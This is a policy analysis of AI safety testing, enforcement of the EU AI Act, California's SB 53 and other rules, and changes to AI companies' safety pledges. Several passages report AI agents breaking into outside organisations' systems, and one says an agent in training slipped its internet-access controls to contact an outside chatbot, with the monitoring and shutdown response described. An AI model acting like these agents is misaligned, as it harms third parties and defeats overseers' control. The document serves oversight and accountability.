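Counts of testing agreements have been misleading in several ways. The number of American agreements rose from two to five between 2024 and May 2026, a real gain in coverage, but public reports on American models stopped in the same period. Britain's agreements apparently stayed in place in September 2026 while Anthropic was withholding models. The US centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without an agreement, because anyone could download them.

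Observers can track testing better by keeping a record for each frontier model released in a year, noting whether a government body tested it before release, for how long, with which safeguards and with what public result. Many entries will be blank at first, but the blanks are also informative, because a company or ministry can fill them in without revealing anything dangerous, and an observer can ask why it has not.

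The same record would still be necessary if testing became compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments, and proposes a federal law built around a mandatory evaluation by the US centre before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the plan. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If companies submitted 20 models in a year and the centre could finish only 12 evaluations in time, the other eight could legally be released without a completed test.

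## Enforcement

A compulsory test protects people only if someone acts when a company skips it. A legislature can give a regulator the power to punish, and the regulator can hire staff and write procedures, without any company ever being penalized. Headlines tend to blur the difference between having a power, preparing to use it and using it. For example, "The EU can now fine AI companies" sounds like "the EU is investigating OpenAI", but only the second describes the EU using its power.

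### What a maximum fine is worth

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people treat breaking the law partly as a gamble. In the simplest version of his model, the expected penalty is the chance that the authorities catch and punish an offender, multiplied by the size of the punishment. Someone who cares only about money breaks the law whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty.

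Suppose an AI company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and could save €30 million by skipping a safety test. The EU requires the test, and California requires it because the company promised it in its own safety framework. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum EU fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so this company could be fined €600 million. Under California's SB 53, it could be fined $1 million per violation. The table treats one dollar as equal to one euro.

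| Chance of punishment | Expected fine in the EU | Expected fine in California |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €12m | €0.02m |
| 5% | €30m | €0.05m |
| 50% | €300m | €0.5m |
| 100% | €600m | €1m |

In the EU, a company can no longer expect to save money by skipping the test once the chance of the maximum fine passes 5 per cent. In California, skipping it saves money even if punishment is certain, unless the state can prove more than 30 violations. SB 53 therefore depends heavily on companies caring about their reputation or about private lawsuits that use the violation as evidence.

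The EU's fixed amount raises the possible fine for smaller firms. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined €15 million, which is 7.5 per cent of its turnover, whereas a 3 per cent fine would be only €6 million.

The chance of punishment is the product of several chances. If the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of discovering the skipped test, a 50 per cent chance of proving it and a 25 per cent chance of then deciding to fine, the overall chance is 5 per cent. A staff cut that halves the chance of discovery lowers the expected fine from €30 million to €15 million. Halving the maximum fine would have the same effect, but legislators would have to vote on it in public. Enforcement can therefore weaken while a ledger of legal duties stays unchanged. Research on crime, including Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, has generally found that the certainty of getting caught deters people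 more than the severity of the punishment.

The formula leaves out sanctions other than fines, which a company may also fear. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, but they may have other sanctions. If the invented company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a complete sales ban there would cost it about €11 million a day in revenue, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in 55 days. A restriction on one model would cost less, and the company might get around it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), considers market restriction one of the AI Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can shut down one model and use another.

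### What the European Commission has done

In the year before the Commission could fine anyone, its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with the providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

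| Stage | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Having the power | Since 2 August the Commission can demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and impose fines |
| Preparing to use it | Rules of procedure, a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 experts |
| Using it | Formal information requests to more than 30 companies |
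| Next step | Formal proceedings that could end in a fine, which the Commission had not opened against OpenAI or Anthropic |

The preparations for enforcement look serious. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate channel for businesses that build on another company's model to report its provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the rules of procedure, lets evaluators demand a model's weights and source code, and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch how officials test its model.

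The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, calls supervision before then "very cooperative". The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

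In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

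On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said in a statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the everyday sense, but it had not opened a formal case against either.

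The distinction matters less than one might expect, because the Commission can use most of its powers before it opens proceedings. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market at that stage if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. To fine a provider, the Commission has to open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can impose the fine up to five years after the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and each step in an investigation interrupts that period.

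The Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law, gives some idea of how long enforcement normally takes. It began to apply to the largest online platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic moved at the same speed, it would open at about the time Bloomberg predicted and end in a fine around the end of 2028. The absence of fines in December 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of a retreat.

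### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a respectable argument that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in a memorandum on the Act, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption also makes sense, because punishing companies for what they discover in testing could lead them to test less.

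The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, a company may experiment freely but must still assess the risks of the experiment. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's notification rule also supports this view. A company has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will belong to the most advanced class, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

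Apollo Research takes a position between these two. It argues that the exemption ends once a company starts using the model internally, even if no customer has seen it. The Act would then cover an agent that already writes code for the company's engineers, but not one that exists only in a test. The exemption also excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase hardly describes an accidental break-in. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that it means temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval.

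Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market. That suggests the answer may differ between powers. The Commission's reading seems stronger on the duty to assess risks, but it is hard to see how officials could recall a model that nobody has released.

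Timing could cause a second dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A failure that continued after 2 August would be a safer basis for a fine.

If the Commission brings a case and a court accepts the exemption, the Act will turn out to have been narrower since 2024 than officials believed. That would be a serious gap in the law but not a retreat. If the Commission drops the matter without testing the argument in court, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it acted out of legal caution or lack of will.

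### California, Washington and Seoul

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The accusation shows that outsiders can check a release against a framework, though a public accusation is not enforcement.

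State prosecutors often neither confirm nor deny that they are investigating, so a lawsuit or settlement may be the first step the public sees. That makes a low count of enforcement actions harder to interpret in California than in the EU, where the Commission announced its information requests. Outsiders will have a little more information from 2027, when the state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the safety incidents that companies report.

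The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has reversed an enforcement action against an AI company. In 2024 it banned Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, from selling such a service. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the agency to review old cases for such burdens. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had also voted against the case in 2024, so the reversal reflects an older legal disagreement as well as the new policy.

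The same agency opened new AI cases in 2025. It sued Air AI over claims about how much money customers would make, and ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. An accurate account of the agency's enforcement has to include both these new cases and the cancelled order. None of these actions concerned catastrophic risk, so they provide little evidence about frontier safety either way.

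South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Until that grace period ends, an observer cannot infer from the absence of fines whether companies are complying. Even afterwards, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

A grace period can be useful because it gives companies time to learn new rules and officials time to explain them. The EU also allowed a year, but its legislators wrote the end date into the Act, while the Korean government chose a minimum length and can extend it. Repeated extensions would be a retreat even if the wording of the law stayed the same.

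### Reading a count of zero

A regulator may have imposed no fines because companies are obeying the law, because it isn't finding the violations, because the law is too new for a case to have finished, or because officials know of violations and prefer not to act. Other facts can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Companies comply | Officials inspect companies or evaluate models and find few problems; outsiders find few as well |
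| Detection is weak | Researchers or journalists discover incidents first; few staff have the skills to inspect a model; officials rely on companies' own reports |
| The law is new | Officials send information requests, then open proceedings, at a pace similar to that under comparable laws |
| Officials are unwilling | They have strong evidence but let months pass without a decision, cancel old orders or extend grace periods |

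The EU's enforcement record as of December 2026 is best explained by the law being new, but there is also evidence of weak detection. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made this public in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of the incident by then but had received no formal report from OpenAI. The company had reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

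OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A regulator that depends on such reports could receive very few even as incidents become more common.

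The number of information requests is a better early indicator than the number of fines, but it can also mislead. More than 30 companies received requests in the first month, but sending a standard letter to 30 companies takes much less effort than evaluating one model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, called the requests a necessary first step that could not enforce the Act "on their own". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks enough political backing, resources and technical expertise.

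Strong language from officials is even weaker evidence. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. He also said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Nearly three months later, the Commission was still reading the companies' replies. Such a delay is normal in a legal investigation, but the threat did not show how close officials were to carrying it out.

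The lack of fines will be easier to interpret by August 2027, when the Commission will have had its powers for a year. If by then it has evaluated several models, and has either opened cases over the escaped agents or published its reasons for closing the matter, it could be enforcing the law seriously without having fined anyone. If it has done none of this and outsiders keep finding unreported incidents, the law's newness will no longer be a good excuse for the lack of fines.

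## Safety commitments made by AI companies

AI companies made most of their safety commitments voluntarily, and no regulator enforces them. The companies can rewrite these commitments, and they keep their budgets and staff lists private. Outsiders can still compare a stated baseline with what happened later, but they have to rely heavily on former employees and on what the companies choose to disclose.

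### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

That wording committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to, because it fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, the team would get 20 over four years, or five a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2025, the team's share would be 1 per cent, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

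OpenAI apparently failed to meet even that commitment. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team had never received close to 20 per cent. Staff had not agreed on how to calculate the figure. Leike wrote publicly when he left that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the account given by anonymous former employees, who may bear a grudge. OpenAI published no figures that would settle the matter.

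The shortage began while the team still had its name and both its leaders. Sutskever and Leike resigned that May, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

No single team has clearly replaced OpenAI's Superalignment team. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic within three months. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and disbanded in February 2026, was never a real successor because it mainly promoted the company's mission.

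OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes applying alignment techniques at more stages of training and investing "aggressively" in research, without giving an amount. It puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. This figure matches OpenAI's 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If the monitored models used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would take 2 per cent of the total. Monitoring today's models is also a different job from learning to control smarter ones. The alignment work has continued without the team, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it now gets more than the company promised in 2023.

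### Three frameworks, version by version

Safety frameworks are easier to check because companies publish them and outsiders can compare versions. Outsiders can also compare them with a common baseline set at Seoul in May 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

| Company | Removed or made conditional | Added |
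|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards; research on newer risks such as sandbagging |
| Anthropic, September 2023 to July 2026 | Removed the pledge to pause training if safety measures fell behind | A safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review |
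| Google DeepMind, May 2024 to September 2025 | "Would" put a model on hold became "may"; following the framework may depend on what other developers do | Manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company |

OpenAI's first framework proposed scoring each model's risk in several categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI release a model with High capabilities once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For models at the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The two versions are more alike than their wording suggests, since both depend on how well the safeguards work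 and both let OpenAI's leaders overrule the internal group that advises them.

The clause about rivals was the larger change. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It had dropped persuasion because it preferred to handle it through its usage rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, replied that OpenAI was quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that it had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose) without including this in its list of changes.

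Anthropic's 2023 policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

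Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. So the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, and removing it was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. Wise or not, the removal was still a retreat from a written baseline. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without a clear trigger, danger could build slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

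The additions in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) have some substance. They include procedures for publishing risk reports and for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, and an outsider can check whether the reports appear. But the policy is hard to keep track of because it changes so often. Anthropic issued four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five in the next five months. It posts marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions, but its version list has none for 3.0, perhaps because it had rewritten too much for a comparison to be readable.

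Google DeepMind's change is the easiest to miss. Its May 2024 framework said that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put the model on hold or take other steps to keep it from crossing the threshold. From February 2025, the framework said that the company's response "may" include a hold. Google argued that one developer's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. It also added several risks to the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that nine companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's, have capability thresholds, but this count does not show how firmly each company has promised to act when a model crosses one.

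### Promises that depend on competitors

The argument for these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. A pledge it would break under pressure is also worth little, and may lead governments to think no law is necessary. The argument against them is that a company makes such a pledge for the moment when competition makes it hard to stop, so a pledge that competition cancels never constrains the company.

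When a safety commitment depends on what rivals do, its effect depends on what their behaviour permits. A promise to pause if rivals do can help companies slow down together. A rule that lets a company release a model because it adds little to the risk from rivals can make everyone less safe, even if every company follows it. For example, if each release may raise the total risk by up to 10 per cent, eight releases can more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

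In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one too. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). None defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. In the autumn, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures. By December the company was proposing shared capability limits for all developers, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The company left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

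### What the scorecards grade

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the summer 2026 edition of its index. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged the results.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
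| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Yet Anthropic's overall grade did not change, and its framework still scored highest. The grades measure how good a company's practices are, so a company can retreat and still rank ahead of the others. The reviewers' comments are therefore more useful than the grades for detecting a retreat.

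The edition also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. A company's grade could have dropped partly because the index now covers more topics.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to add their own controls. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so a low grade can partly reflect a failure to respond.

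In a narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on their frameworks alone, using 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

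The researchers also found several reasons why outsiders struggle to tell when a company has broken its word. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important decisions, including pausing. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. Readers cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and the reasons for them.

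This study grades documents, and its authors acknowledge that a written commitment may not match what a company does. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since the study came out. The index covers more conduct because it includes safety benchmarks, incidents and the tests companies ran on their current models, but it too depends heavily on what companies publish. Its evidence stopped a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though its reviewers had already spotted a relevant weakness and urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely, "rather than after".

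### OpenAI's two pauses

Weeks after the index criticised companies for dropping their pause pledges, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, which the company had not applied to any model before.

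The pause is evidence that the Preparedness Framework affected what OpenAI did, although the break-in alone would have been reason enough to pause. The pause was also only partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause followed another breach on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

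Outsiders can compare those timings with a promise OpenAI had made in August. Staff were expected to pause the activity after an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alarm fell into that category, staff took about two hours too long.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules. Frontier training now takes place without internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a real improvement, but most of the delay in September came before the order, so the faster switch would have saved little time unless staff had also decided sooner.

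日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the safety evidence falls short of its standard. This partly restores the pause pledges, although OpenAI sets the standard and judges the evidence. Its plans for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) are less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", but argued that companies should have to produce some structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this type.

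Readers also have to check which document contains a promise. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. The framework covers models the company has released, and internal use only in some cases. The agents that caused the trouble in July ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

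On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for breaking its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had disclosed.

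Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were meant to protect secrets or silence critics. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but one that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. Three departures are also little evidence of the size of OpenAI's safety staff, which it doesn't publish. Later events may be more informative. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and METR could say publicly whether its access has changed. If staff raised fewer concerns, that would be a worse sign than the dismissals, but only OpenAI could count those concerns.

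### The White House accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September with Trump, as did OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They agreed to the internal controls, outside auditors and board committees described earlier. They also agreed to protections against AI systems getting unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

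How much these steps add depends on what each company already did. OpenAI's board already had a safety and security committee, so that step required nothing new of the company. An auditor with real access could add a good deal at companies whose frameworks don't provide for one. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

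Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. He has since set up his Super Intelligence Force, but in November ABC News reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Without a deadline or a public list of auditors, a signatory could do nothing for a year and nobody could show that it had broken its word.

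### What an outsider can verify

| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What the company would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | Almost nothing beyond former employees' accounts | Amounts for safety research and for monitoring, and the company's total |
| Safety framework | The wording of each version | A reason for every clause it weakens |
| Pause in training | The announcement | Which runs stopped, for how long, and confirmation from someone outside |
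| Fast shutdown | The incidents the company reports | The time from alarm to decision, and from decision to halt, for every serious incident |
| Safety staff | Departures that become public | The number of people in safety jobs, on the same date each year |
| White House accord | Whether a company has named an auditor | The auditor's scope, access and main findings |

Companies would resist publishing their total computing power, because competitors could use the figure to estimate what they are training. They could instead set the 2023 total at 100 and report later totals, and the amount used for safety, on the same scale. In the earlier example, the team's five units would stay at five while the company's total rose from 100 to 500. Readers could see that the company had kept its promise while safety's share fell from 5% to 1%.

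Pauses are harder to prove, because a company can stop one training run and quietly start another. An auditor with access to the company's data-centre records could confirm which large runs had stopped without disclosing their purpose. The research groups METR and Redwood Research have published their own investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI has shown that it can let outsiders examine sensitive systems and report what they find.
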